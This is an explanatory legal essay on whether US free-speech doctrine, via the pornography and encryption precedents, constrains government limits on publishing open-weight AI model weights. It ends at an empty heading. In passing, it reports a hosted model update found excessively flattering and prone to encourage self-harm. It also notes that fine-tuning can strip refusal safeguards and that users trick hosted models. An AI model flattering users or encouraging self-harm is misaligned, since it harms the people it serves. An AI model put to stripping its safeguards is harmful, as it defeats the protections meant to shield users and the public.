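# Least Restrictive Means and Government Limits on Open-Weight AI Models

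## Open-weight release and how courts review limits on it

Under the least restrictive means requirement in American constitutional law, a government that restricts speech because of its content normally has to prove that no milder measure would have served its purpose as well. Judges have applied the rule to protest signs and pornographic websites. It is unsettled whether the rule also binds a government that wants to stop a company from publishing an AI model, and the question has become a practical one. Hedlin (2026), who opposes a ban on openly published models, noted in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some AI safety experts expect one "before too long". A release limit is any government rule or order that bars, delays or sets conditions on the open publication of a model.

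### What a developer publishes and what it gives up

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which together determine what the model produces in response to a given input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.

The leading American companies have mostly kept their weights private. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) describes how they run the models on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers without giving the customer the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, sorts release arrangements into seven levels.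 At the most closed level, no outsider can use the model at all. Then come chat apps, APIs, and APIs that also let customers fine-tune the model, which means giving it further training that changes its behaviour. Published weights come next, and at the most open level anyone may use the weights, training data and code without restriction. Most developers of open-weight models withhold the training data and training code, so "open source" is usually the wrong name for what they release.

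*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a company can do after release if it hosts its model: monitor use, limit how many requests a customer makes, investigate abuse, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. The company loses all of these powers over downloaded copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

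In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that the company could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer in the world. A developer cannot switch off a model for everyone once its weights have been published.

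Open-weight models are also harder to fix after release. A host can push a correction to everyone at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people adopt it. Safeguards are easier to remove too. Some are separate filters that screen requests or answers, and anyone running the model themselves can leave them out. Others come from training the model to refuse certain requests, which fine-tuning can undo. Websites such as Hugging Face, where developers post their models, can take one down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone else saved. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that a company can open a closed model at any time, but nobody can reverse that decision.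 The admission carries some weight because Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, co-wrote the framework.

The contrast with hosted models can be overstated. Users also trick hosted models into bypassing their safeguards, and a thief could steal a closed model's weights, although there was no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Tse and colleagues expect the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes so much computing power and skill. For such reasons, policy analysts often prefer to assess marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what closed models, existing open models and other tools already allow. This measure is sensible but hard to apply, and a series of releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot.

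Supporters claim considerable benefits for open release. Outside researchers can examine the model directly, which some research on the inner mechanisms of AI requires and an API does not permit. A hospital or law firm can run the model on its own machines and keep its data in house. People can adapt it to languages that the big companies neglect, and small firms and poorer countries get a capable model without spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train one. Tse and colleagues add that openness spreads power over AI beyond a few companies and countries. Which of these benefits involve speech matters to a judge, because the constitutional tests measure burdens on speech. A scholar who studies a model's weights and publishes the findings has an obvious free-speech interest, while a hospital's interest in keeping its records private is real but hardly expressive.

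### The three levels of review

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", but courts do not strike down every law that affects speech. They choose one of three levels of review, which determines how strong the government's reasons must be and how closely the law must fit them. The Supreme Court restated all three in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), a case about a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check their visitors' ages.

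| Level of review | Interest the government needs | How closely the rule must fit | Who carries the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Legitimate | Some conceivable set of facts makes the rule reasonable | In effect, the challenger |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Important, and unrelated to suppressing speech | The rule burdens no more speech than necessary, or not substantially more | The government |
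| Strict scrutiny | Compelling | The rule is the least restrictive means | The government |

The burden of proof often decides the case. Under both strict and intermediate scrutiny, the government must prove that its law passes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025). Under rational basis review, a law stands if judges can conceive of any facts that would justify it, so the challenger must rebut even justifications the legislature may never have considered.

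Only strict scrutiny requires the government to use the least restrictive means. A restriction passes only if the government proves that no alternative that burdens speech less, which judges usually call a "less restrictive alternative", would be equally effective in achieving its aim. A less effective alternative does not invalidate the law, but the government must prove that it is less effective. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the government lost because it had not shown that filtering software would be less effective than a criminal statute at protecting children from online pornography. Few laws survive strict scrutiny, and in *Paxton* the Supreme Court reasoned that the test works only if it is almost always fatal to the law under review.

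### *Ward* and the looser test

Intermediate scrutiny sounds similar but is much more forgiving. A case about rock concerts settled this. After years of complaints about loud concerts at a bandshell in Central Park, New York City in 1986 required all performers there to use the city's sound equipment and technician. Rock Against Racism, a group that put on a yearly concert, sued. A federal appeals court sided with the group because the city had less restrictive options. It could have told the group's own technician to stay below a set volume, installed a device that capped the volume or, as a last resort, cut the power.

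The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989). Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that a content-neutral rule about the time, place or manner of speech "need not be the least restrictive or least intrusive means" of serving the government's interest. It was enough that the interest "would be achieved less effectively absent the regulation". The Court said the appeals judges had been wrong to search through every alternative they could imagine.

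A rule like the city's still may not burden substantially more speech than necessary, and it must leave people ample other ways to communicate. Kennedy contrasted the city's sound rule with a ban on handing out leaflets, which would suppress a great deal of harmless speech to prevent litter or fraud. A complete ban can be upheld, but only if each activity it covers is "an appropriately targeted evil". By the same reasoning, a ban on all open-weight AI models would be hard to defend because it would cover models too weak to be dangerous. A limit on only the few most capable models would have a better chance.

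The ruling would also help a regulator because the Supreme Court judged the sound rule by the overall problem the city faced, not by the concerts of the one group that sued. For example, the city could rely on the fact that some earlier performers had been too quiet for their audiences, even though nobody had accused Rock Against Racism of this. By the same reasoning, a developer probably could not defeat a release limit just by showing that its own model was harmless.

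### What decides the level

Judges choose a level of scrutiny by asking whether the rule restricts speech and, if so, whether it is content-based.

Commentators disagree about whether model weights are speech at all. Rozenshtein (2024) argued in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights function mainly as instructions to a machine, while another essay in Lawfare, a legal publication, claimed that language models are "pure speech". Vagle still called the question unclear in October 2026. If weights are not speech and a limit on them burdens no one else's speech, the limit faces only rational basis review and would very likely survive a First Amendment challenge. The same low level of review applies to a few kinds of speech that have never been protected, including fraud, defamation and incitement.

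A law is content-based if it applies because of the topic or message of speech, and content-neutral if it applies for some other reason, such as noise. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws and intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral ones. Under *Ward*, the government's purpose controls, so a rule is neutral if officials can justify it without referring to content. A regulator that limited models capable of helping someone build a biological weapon would say that the rule targets what the model can do, much as New York targeted loud amplifiers. The developer would answer that a model gives this help by producing text, so the rule depends on what the text says. Both readings are plausible. The regulator has to rule out milder alternatives if judges accept the developer's reading, but not if they accept the regulator's.

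The standard of review is less settled when a law regulates conduct and burdens speech only incidentally. The Congressional Research Service reports that, after *Paxton*, two federal appeals courts ruled on such laws on the same day. The Eighth Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny to a state law that banned certain gender transition procedures for minors and restricted referrals, while the Sixth Circuit applied rational basis review to a state's licensing rules for online auctions. Both laws were upheld. A regulator who persuades judges that publishing weights is mainly conduct would therefore not know which standard to expect, though neither would require the least restrictive means.

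The history of the Texas law shows how much the level of scrutiny matters. The trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, in part because Texas could instead have encouraged parents to install filtering software. The appeals court applied rational basis review and lifted the block. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law, six to three. The statute and the milder alternative were the same at each stage. Under intermediate scrutiny, the majority could accept that filters might work as well as age checks or better and still uphold the law.

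### Prior restraint

Courts reviewing a limit on speech consider its timing as well as the content of the speech. A prior restraint is an order or licensing rule that stops publication in advance rather than penalizing it afterward. The dissenters in *Ward* thought the city's control of the sound system was a prior restraint. The Supreme Court's majority said the question was whether a rule "authorizes suppression of speech in advance of its expression", and it disagreed with the dissenters because the technician could turn the volume down but had no authority to forbid a concert.

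If weights are speech, requiring developers to obtain a licence before publishing them would be a prior restraint, the kind of restriction American judges distrust most. But a government worried about catastrophe will want to act before release, because nobody can recall published weights and a later penalty would come too late to contain the model.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment difficulty is manageable. In their view, classifying AI research as secret would be a "classic" prior restraint, which judges presume unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A scheme for approving model releases would be an "administrative" prior restraint, which they expect to survive even if the First Amendment covers AI development. They also favour restricting dangerous models, so their reading is a hopeful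 one. Vagle is more guarded and advises lawmakers to build First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme for weights, whether or not the weights count as speech.

Under current US law, a government must rule out milder measures before it limits open-weight release if the court applies strict scrutiny, but not if it applies either of the other two levels of review. The first thing to look for in a US case is which level the judges chose and why, because that determines whether a milder alternative can defeat the law. European judges ask a related question under the name of proportionality.

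## The pornography cases and how a milder alternative defeats a law

Much of what American judges have said about milder alternatives comes from cases about pornography. Hardly anyone in these cases disputed that the government has a compelling interest in protecting children from sexually explicit material. But adults have a right to see such material unless it is legally obscene, and a law that kept it from children was likely to restrict adults too. Each case therefore came down to whether the government could have protected children equally well with a milder measure.

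### Phone lines and the first internet law

*Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989) concerned "dial-a-porn", recorded sexual messages that callers paid to hear. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had settled on credit cards, access codes and scrambling to keep children off the lines, but Congress banned the messages outright. The Supreme Court struck down the ban on messages that were indecent but not obscene, because Congress had gathered no evidence about how well the FCC's rules worked.

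In 1998, a House of Representatives committee misread the decision, citing the Court as having found that the FCC's approach "would be extremely effective". Judge Lowell Reed (2007), in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Gonzales*, noticed that the committee had dropped the words that opened the sentence, "For all we know from this record". The Court had found only that nobody had shown the milder rules to be ineffective, which was enough to defeat the ban.

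*Reno v. ACLU* (1997) applied this approach to the internet. The Communications Decency Act of 1996 had made it a crime to expose minors to indecent material online, and the Court struck down those provisions partly because milder alternatives existed. Later courts adopted the Court's wording, under which a law that suppresses a large amount of speech that adults may receive is unacceptable if a milder alternative would be "at least as effective" in serving the law's purpose.

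### *Playboy* and the opt-out that hardly anyone used

In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a milder alternative could defeat a law even though almost no one had used it.

Cable companies scrambled their adult channels so that only paying customers could watch, but the older equipment was unreliable. Pictures or sound sometimes came through, a fault known as signal bleed, and a child changing channels might come across them. In 1996, Congress ordered cable operators to scramble sexually oriented channels completely or carry them only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Better scrambling cost too much to install across a whole system, so most operators (69 percent in one survey) moved the programmes to the night hours. For two-thirds of the day, no home in those areas could receive the channels, even if no children lived there. Between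 30 and 50 percent of adult-programme viewing had taken place before 10 p.m.

The rule was content-based because it covered channels devoted mainly to sexual programming but not signal bleed from HBO or the Disney Channel, so strict scrutiny applied. The milder alternative was another section of the same statute, which required operators to block any channel completely, for free, for any household that asked. From March 1996 to May 1997, while a court order suspended the stricter rule, this opt-out was the only federal blocking rule in force, and fewer than 0.5 percent of subscribers used it. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, admitted that the public had greeted it "with a collective yawn".

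The government took the weak public response as proof that the opt-out had failed. The trial judges saw three possible explanations. Household blocking might not work, for technical or other reasons. Customers might not have known about it, since the statute did not require operators to advertise it properly. Or families might have worried less about signal bleed than Congress supposed. Only the first explanation would have saved the law. The judges found that the first and third fitted the evidence equally well, and they could not tell whether customers had received enough notice. Kennedy called this a draw at best and wrote that "the tie goes to free expression" because the government carried the burden of proof.

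The government also presented little evidence of harm. An expert estimated that signal bleed might reach 39 million homes with 29.5 million children, but nobody had surveyed how many children saw anything, how clearly or for how long. The remaining evidence was a handful of complaints from two city councillors, eighteen individuals, a US senator and the officials of one city, over the 16 years Playboy had been broadcasting. The trial court had asked in advance for better evidence, but the government did not provide it.

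Two parts of Kennedy's reasoning make the test harder for governments than the result alone would suggest. He accepted as an alternative an improved version of the opt-out, publicized through inserts in monthly bills and announcements on other channels. The government objected that this version was hypothetical and unproven, but Kennedy replied that the government had to prove it would not work. The Court also refused to presume, as the government argued, that many parents who knew about the problem would still do nothing out of inertia or distraction. It added that an interest in overruling informed parents was not compelling enough to justify so broad a restriction. The night-hours rule also had gaps, since teenagers can be alone with a television after 10 p.m., and nobody had compared the two measures.

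It is hard to prove how people would respond to a notice that nobody has sent them, but the government could have done more. If operators had advertised the opt-out well for a year and still received almost no requests, that would have ruled out ignorance as an explanation, but not indifference. Four of the nine justices dissented in *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group, Inc.* Breyer, dissenting, accepted that an alternative defeats a law only if it is "at least as effective", but disagreed with how the majority applied that standard.

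### *Ashcroft* and filtering software

In 1998 Congress replaced the law the Court had struck down in *Reno* with the Child Online Protection Act (COPA), which made it a crime to post material "harmful to minors" on the web for commercial purposes. The penalty was a fine of up to $50,000 and up to six months in prison. Congress defined this material by adapting the Court's obscenity test to people under 17. A website owner could escape conviction by showing that the site had required a credit card, an adult access code or some other reasonable check on age. The day after the president signed the law, a group of web publishers and readers sued. The plaintiffs, who were not pornographers, included a condom retailer, a sex educator and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which sued partly on behalf of the poet Lawrence Ferlinghetti.

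A trial judge blocked the law in February 1999, before anyone had been prosecuted under it. The case reached the U.S. Supreme Court twice. The second time, in *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), five justices kept the block in place, and Kennedy again wrote for the majority.

The challengers had proposed filtering software, which a parent installs to stop a computer from displaying sexual material. Kennedy first considered whether filters were milder than COPA, and readily concluded that they were. A filter blocks material on the receiving computer, while COPA restricted it at the source. With filters, adults without children don't have to identify themselves or give out a card number, parents can switch the filter off for their own use, and publishers don't risk prison.

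He also wrote that filters "may well be more effective" than the law because they block foreign websites too, and one witness had estimated that 40 percent of the material came from abroad. Filters can screen email as well as the web. Children with credit cards could also pass the law's age check. A commission that Congress created in COPA had scored the options for effectiveness, giving 7.4 to filters run by internet providers and 6.5 to filters on home computers, compared with 5.9 for adult identification services and 5.5 for credit card checks.

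But the case did not depend on these scores. The challengers only had to point to a plausible milder alternative, without offering evidence that it was better. The government then had to prove that the alternative would be less effective than COPA. It was not enough to show that filters had flaws or that COPA would do some good. The trial judge had found in 1999 that neither side had presented figures on how often filters blocked too much or too little, and under this rule the lack of figures counted against the government.

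Kennedy also answered the objection that Congress cannot order parents to install filtering software. He wrote that Congress could encourage parents to use it, give schools and libraries strong incentives to do the same, and help the industry develop better filters. A less restrictive alternative can therefore count even if it depends on the cooperation of private people.

Because the trial judge had only blocked the law temporarily, the Court sent the case back for a full trial. The facts in the record were five years old, and the number of computers hosting internet content had since grown from about 37 million to 233 million. A day after the decision, *Less restrictive but equally effective alternatives* (2004), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, said it was hard to see how more fact-finding would satisfy the Court. The prediction was right about the outcome, although the trial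 produced much better evidence than anyone had in 2004.

### What the trial found about filters

Reed heard the case over four weeks in late 2006. He accepted the testimony of the challengers' expert that filters generally block about 95 percent of sexually explicit material. The government's experts had also tested filters on three samples of web pages and estimated how much of the explicit material in each sample came from outside the United States.

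| Sample of web pages | Explicit pages blocked by the best filter (AOL) | Explicit pages blocked by the other filters | Explicit pages from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of the most popular searches | 98.7% | 87.4–98.6% | 12.6% |
| Results of randomly chosen searches | 93.8% | 56.6–90% | 11.6% |
| Pages drawn at random from search engine indexes | 91.1–91.4% | 39.8–87.6% | 44.4–55.8% |

Reed read COPA as applying only to American websites, so the last column shows the largest share of explicit pages the law could have reached. If every American site had complied, the law would have reached at most about 87 percent of the explicit pages that popular searches returned and about half of those in the indexes. The AOL filter blocked more than the law's maximum share in every sample, while the weakest filters blocked less in two of the three.

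Reed used these numbers somewhat inconsistently. He measured the law's foreign gap on the index pages, where it was largest, and found that about half of explicit sites were foreign. But when he summed up the filters, he cited the figure of nearly 99 percent from popular searches. That choice is partly defensible because children are more likely to see popular pages than random ones, but he should then have used the smaller foreign gap from popular searches too. A consistent comparison would have reduced the filters' lead without changing the result for a good filter.

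The filters also blocked harmless pages. The government's expert reported that the AOL filter wrongly blocked about a fifth of the non-explicit pages from popular searches. Reed distrusted this figure because the expert had sometimes counted pages that the filter was set to block for other reasons, such as violence. He also thought that letting pornography through was a worse error than blocking innocent pages, because the law's purpose was to protect children and a parent could unblock a page.

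Reed found that the law itself would work poorly, partly because no product on the market reliably established an internet user's age. The card companies prohibited websites from using credit or debit cards as an age check. Even the government's expert estimated that about 22 percent of 12- to 17-year-olds had access to a payment card, and the challengers put the share at about half of all minors. Reed also doubted that officials would enforce the law widely. In 1998, the Justice Department had warned Congress that COPA might divert investigators from child pornography cases, and between 2000 and 2005 the department had brought fewer than 20 obscenity prosecutions that did not also involve crimes against children. So he compared filters with COPA as officials would probably have enforced it, rather than with what the law might have achieved in theory.

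Congress had confined COPA to commercial material on the web because the Court had found the earlier law too broad, but the narrower law left more material untouched, which made filters look better by comparison. Reed recognized this problem and declined to count COPA's failure to cover email and file sharing against it, reasoning that Congress may tackle a problem in stages. He still blocked the law permanently in March 2007. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld his decision in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Mukasey* (2008). The Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal in 2009, as Media Coalition records, ending ten years of litigation.

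### Breyer's objection

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting from the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Ashcroft*, thought the majority should have compared filters alone with filters plus age checks. He argued that filters were part of the status quo, not an alternative to the law, because parents could already buy them when Congress passed it. Leaving the status quo alone is always milder than passing a law, he wrote, but it does nothing about a problem that persists in spite of it. Congress had acted because children were still seeing pornography even though filters were on sale.

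He listed several problems with relying on filters. They let some pornography through, blocked innocent pages, and cost about $40, which not every family could spare. They also required parents who were able to supervise, but more than 28 million school-age children had no parent at home during working hours, and many spent their afternoons at friends' houses.

Reed's figures allow a rough test of the objection. Suppose a filter stops 95 of every 100 explicit pages and an age-check law stops every American page, or about 50 in 100, which is a generous assumption for the law. In a home with a filter, adding the law cuts the number of pages that get through from 5 to 2 or 3. In a home without one, the law cuts the number from 100 to 50. Breyer was right that the law would have added something, and it would have added a lot for unfiltered homes.

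If the government must choose between the two measures, the better choice depends on how many families use filters. On the same assumptions, filters stop more pornography overall only if at least 53 percent of homes with children use them. The majority did not ask for this figure. It followed *Playboy* in refusing to assume that informed parents would fail to act, and it left the government to prove that they would. This is the weakest point in the majority's reasoning, because it relied on a legal presumption instead of evidence about filter use, the fact that mattered most.

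Kennedy, however, identified a serious defect in Breyer's own comparison. Adding a restriction to existing measures nearly always achieves something extra. If that were enough, the government could justify almost any restriction, and looking for milder alternatives would be pointless. Breyer replied that the extra benefit was not enough, since a judge would still have to weigh the burden on speech. He considered that burden modest because he read COPA as covering little beyond legally obscene material. But a judge who weighs benefits against burdens is no longer applying the least restrictive means requirement in its strict form. The majority wanted the government to exhaust milder measures before restricting speech, even where adding a restriction would do some further good.

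The appeals court gave the same answer in 2008, when the government described filters as the belt and COPA as the suspenders. Library Journal's *Appeals Court Says Child Online Protection Act is Unconstitutional* reported the judges' reply that if the belt works at least as well, the government may not prosecute people for going without suspenders. This argument is decisive when the milder measure works well. It is less convincing when both measures leave substantial harm and each would catch cases the other misses.

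Breyer also made a better argument, that encouraging the use of filters could mean almost anything, including free computers for every family and federal employees to train the parents. Some such scheme would surely work with enough money, he wrote, but the Constitution cannot require the government to disprove "magic solutions". A judge can always imagine something slightly milder. The majority answered that an alternative has to be plausible and available, which leaves a good deal of room for argument. The facts of the two cases suggest a limit, since neither ruling relied on a technology that nobody had yet built. Channel blocking and filtering software both existed, and only their wider use was hypothetical.

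### *Paxton* and the return of age checks

Texas passed its age-check law in 2023. It applies to commercial websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *Texas Age Verification Law Upheld*. *Screening Speech* (Easley, 2026) gives the penalty as up to $10,000 a day for each violation. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult industry, sued. Its chairman had told Congress in 1998 that the age checks proposed for COPA were "effective and appropriate", a remark Breyer cited in his *Ashcroft* dissent.

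Under the *Ashcroft* approach, Texas would have had to prove that filters were less effective than age checks. The Supreme Court did not require this in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) because it applied intermediate scrutiny. Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion reasoned that a state may keep material that is obscene for children from them, since they have no right to see it, and that the power to set an age limit includes the power to require proof of age. On this view, adults' right to see the material does not include a right to see it without proving their age. Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech* quotes the conclusion that the law "only incidentally burdens the protected speech of adults".

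The majority did not overrule the earlier cases. It described the laws in those cases as bans that had kept adults as well as children from the material, and said that the Court had never decided what standard applied to an age check alone. That description fits *Sable*, where Congress had banned the phone messages for everybody, much better than it fits *Ashcroft*. COPA also let a website comply by checking ages, and the main difference is that its owner had to prove this as a defence after being charged. That difference matters because a publisher who fears prosecution may stay silent, but it seems a weak reason to change the whole standard of review.

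The reasoning is also hard to reconcile with *Playboy*, where the U.S. Supreme Court said that content-based burdens must pass the same test as content-based bans. Thomas joined the majority in both *Playboy* and *Ashcroft*, and he wrote separately in *Playboy* that he was unwilling to dilute First Amendment standards to save a law the government had not defended as a regulation of obscenity. *Paxton* may be less of a reversal for him than it looks, since he based it on the state's power over material that is obscene for children.

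Justice Elena Kagan dissented, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, according to SCOTUSblog. She argued that the Texas law singles out speech by its content and burdens adults who are entitled to it, and that the Court had applied strict scrutiny in all four earlier cases for that reason. If Texas could protect children equally well while burdening adults less, she thought it should have to do so. She did not question the law's aim, and she left open whether it could survive strict scrutiny.

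How much of the older rule survives depends on how later judges read the words "incidentally burdens". On a narrow reading, *Paxton* covers only rules that check whether a person belongs to a group from which the state may already withhold the material. A ban like the one in *Sable* would still face strict scrutiny, and so would a rule that removed programmes from every home for 16 hours a day. Critics fear a wider reading. *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content*, from the free-speech group FIRE, highlights the majority's new phrase "partially protected speech" and describes the decision as a break with the Court's rulings on similar federal laws. If speech can be partly protected because some of its audience or uses are unprotected, legislators could describe many restrictions as incidental.

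A government that wanted to use *Paxton* to defend a release limit would need an equivalent of the line between adults and children. It might argue that nobody has a right to use a model to build a weapon, so screening people before they download the weights burdens legitimate users only incidentally. That argument supports a screening rule much better than a ban on publication, which would keep the weights from everyone, as the *Sable* ban did with the phone messages. Even for screening, the parallel is loose, because the law has long recognized material that adults may see and children may not, but it has no settled equivalent for model weights.

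### What the *Ashcroft* burden would require of a release limit

If a court applied strict scrutiny to a release limit, the developer would first name plausible milder alternatives, such as safety testing before publication or safeguards trained into the weights. The government would then have to prove that each one was less effective than the limit. Evidence that the safeguards sometimes fail would not be enough, because the limit would sometimes fail too. If foreign developers kept publishing similar models, judges could count that against the limit, as Reed counted foreign websites against COPA. The government could answer that a failed safeguard on published weights cannot be fixed later, as a faulty filter could. It would still need a measured comparison that reflected current technology. If it offered only an estimate of how many people might misuse the model, as it once did for how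 many children might see signal bleed, the evidence would be evenly balanced at best, and the developer would win.

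## The encryption cases and whether model weights are speech

A developer can demand that the government prove milder alternatives would fail, but only if publishing weights counts as speech. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and officials feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide from American intelligence. Three people who wanted to share encryption programs sued, so judges had to consider whether computer code is speech.

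### Source code and object code

Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a language such as C. Even non-programmers can probably understand a line like "total = price + tax". A processor cannot run that text directly, so a program called a compiler first translates it into object code, a long string of 0s and 1s that the processor can execute but hardly anyone can read. Both forms carry the same instructions, and the export rules covered both. The plaintiffs' best argument was that people write source code partly for other people to read.

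### Bernstein's three versions of Snuffle

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish it as a mathematical paper, as source code in C, and as instructions in English for programming a computer to run it. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export any of the three. According to *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, a case summary by EFF, the digital-rights group that represented him, he also had to register as an arms dealer. The department did not say that the paper was exempt until June 1995, after he had sued.

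In 1996, President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Its new rules treated posting an encryption program on the internet as exporting it, unless the author took precautions against foreign downloads. A book of printed source code needed no licence, but the same code on a floppy disk did. Officials judged each application by whether the export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide or to refer the matter to the president, who had no deadline. No court could review the final decision.

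The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled for Bernstein three times and at one point treated even object code as protected language. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which upheld her judgment 2–1 in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Its grounds were narrower, and it took no position on object code. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that source code is "meant to be read and understood by humans", and that cryptographers use it to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was regulating only what the software could do. As Rozenshtein recounts, the judges replied that a program's usefulness to a machine did not cancel its meaning for human readers.

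The rules failed because the licensing scheme burdened scientific expression, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked procedural safeguards. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) presents the case as one in which the government had to meet strict scrutiny, but none of these three faults concerns less restrictive alternatives. Fletcher relied on a Supreme Court precedent under which the government may not make speech depend on an official's unlimited discretion, even if it could ban that manner of speech outright through a neutral rule. Judges worry that an official with such discretion can censor speech without anyone being able to show it. A badly designed licensing scheme for weights might therefore be struck down even if a well-designed ban would be upheld.

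The opinion lasted less than five months. On September 30, 1999, a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and their order, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), withdrew the opinion. A withdrawn opinion binds no court, including the one that issued it, and the larger panel never issued a replacement. The government loosened its encryption rules in January 2000. Accounts differ on how the case ended. Atkinson and colleagues write that the new rules made the dispute moot, while Rozenshtein describes a settlement that let Bernstein post his code. Later judges have cited the withdrawn opinion, but only because they found its reasoning persuasive.

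### Karn's disk and Junger's website

Philip Karn, an engineer, wanted to export a floppy disk of encryption source code that Bruce Schneier had already printed in his book *Applied Cryptography*. The government let the book leave the country but not the disk, although anyone abroad could have typed in the code from the page. In 1996, a federal trial judge in Washington upheld the restriction. He assumed, without deciding, that source code was speech, and found the rule content-neutral. The law then changed and the case went back to the trial court, as Camp noted in *Code as Speech* (2001).

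The exemption for print left authors like Karn another way to publish, but it would be useless to an AI developer. At a thousand numbers to a page, a model with 100 billion weights would fill 100 million pages.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs he wrote to show students how computers work. In 1997, officials told him that four of his five programs fell under the export rules. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing code, but he would need a licence for an electronic copy. The trial judge ruled against him and, in a passage Junger posted online, called source code "a device, like embedded circuitry in a telephone", that performs the encryption it describes. This was not quite right, since source code does nothing until someone compiles it.

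In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code as "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas" about programming. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. They said code keeps this protection even though it is functional, but its function matters when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it. They pointed to intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would relieve them directly.

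The judges in *Junger* returned the case to the trial court because the evidence did not settle whether national security outweighed free exchange, and because the rules had just changed. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group, told the Commerce Department that the government had failed to meet its burden in *Junger*. That overstates the result, because the court described the test without applying it. *Junger* is still the firmest of the three precedents because it binds federal trial courts in Ohio and three other states, unlike *Bernstein*, and because it treats code as both speech and function.

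### The case against protecting weights

Rozenshtein thinks weights belong with object code rather than source code. A programmer can quickly follow the source code for a toy model, but even an expert can't understand its weights by reading them and has to run the model or analyse it with other software. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein added in a later essay that an automated training process, not a human, sets the weights.

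Mark and Scher agree about weights but distinguish them from the algorithms used to train and run a model. Engineers write those algorithms in readable languages and discuss them with one another, so the First Amendment probably protects them. On this view, a regulator could bar a developer from publishing weights far more easily than from publishing the accompanying code or research paper.

Lee Tien, one of Bernstein's lawyers, proposed a theory that supports the same conclusion. *Encryption Source Code* (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2000) reports his view that the First Amendment should presumptively cover any act of communication in which a speaker means to be understood through the conventional meaning of what they say. Source code easily meets this test because programmers share a language, but a model weight such as 0.0173 has no conventional meaning for anyone.

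Supporters of open release might argue that publishing weights teaches other researchers how the model works. The legal scholar Orin Kerr rejected this kind of argument soon after *Junger*, in a passage that Rozenshtein quotes. He argued that the distinction between speech and conduct would disappear if an object counted as speech because it was the best means of conveying information about itself. A padlock would be speech, since taking one apart teaches more than any book about locks, and robbing a bank would be speech about bank robbery.

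Kerr's objection refutes the broad wording of *Junger*, but source code still qualifies as speech because programmers also use it to write to each other. People don't use weights that way. A researcher who downloads a model to study its inner mechanisms is much like the person with the padlock, who learns a great deal from something that nobody wrote as an explanation. The research may be valuable, and publishing the findings is certainly speech, but neither fact makes the weights speech.

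The objection does not apply to the separate claim that weights matter because people can use them, unlike a padlock, to write about other subjects.

### The case for weights as speech

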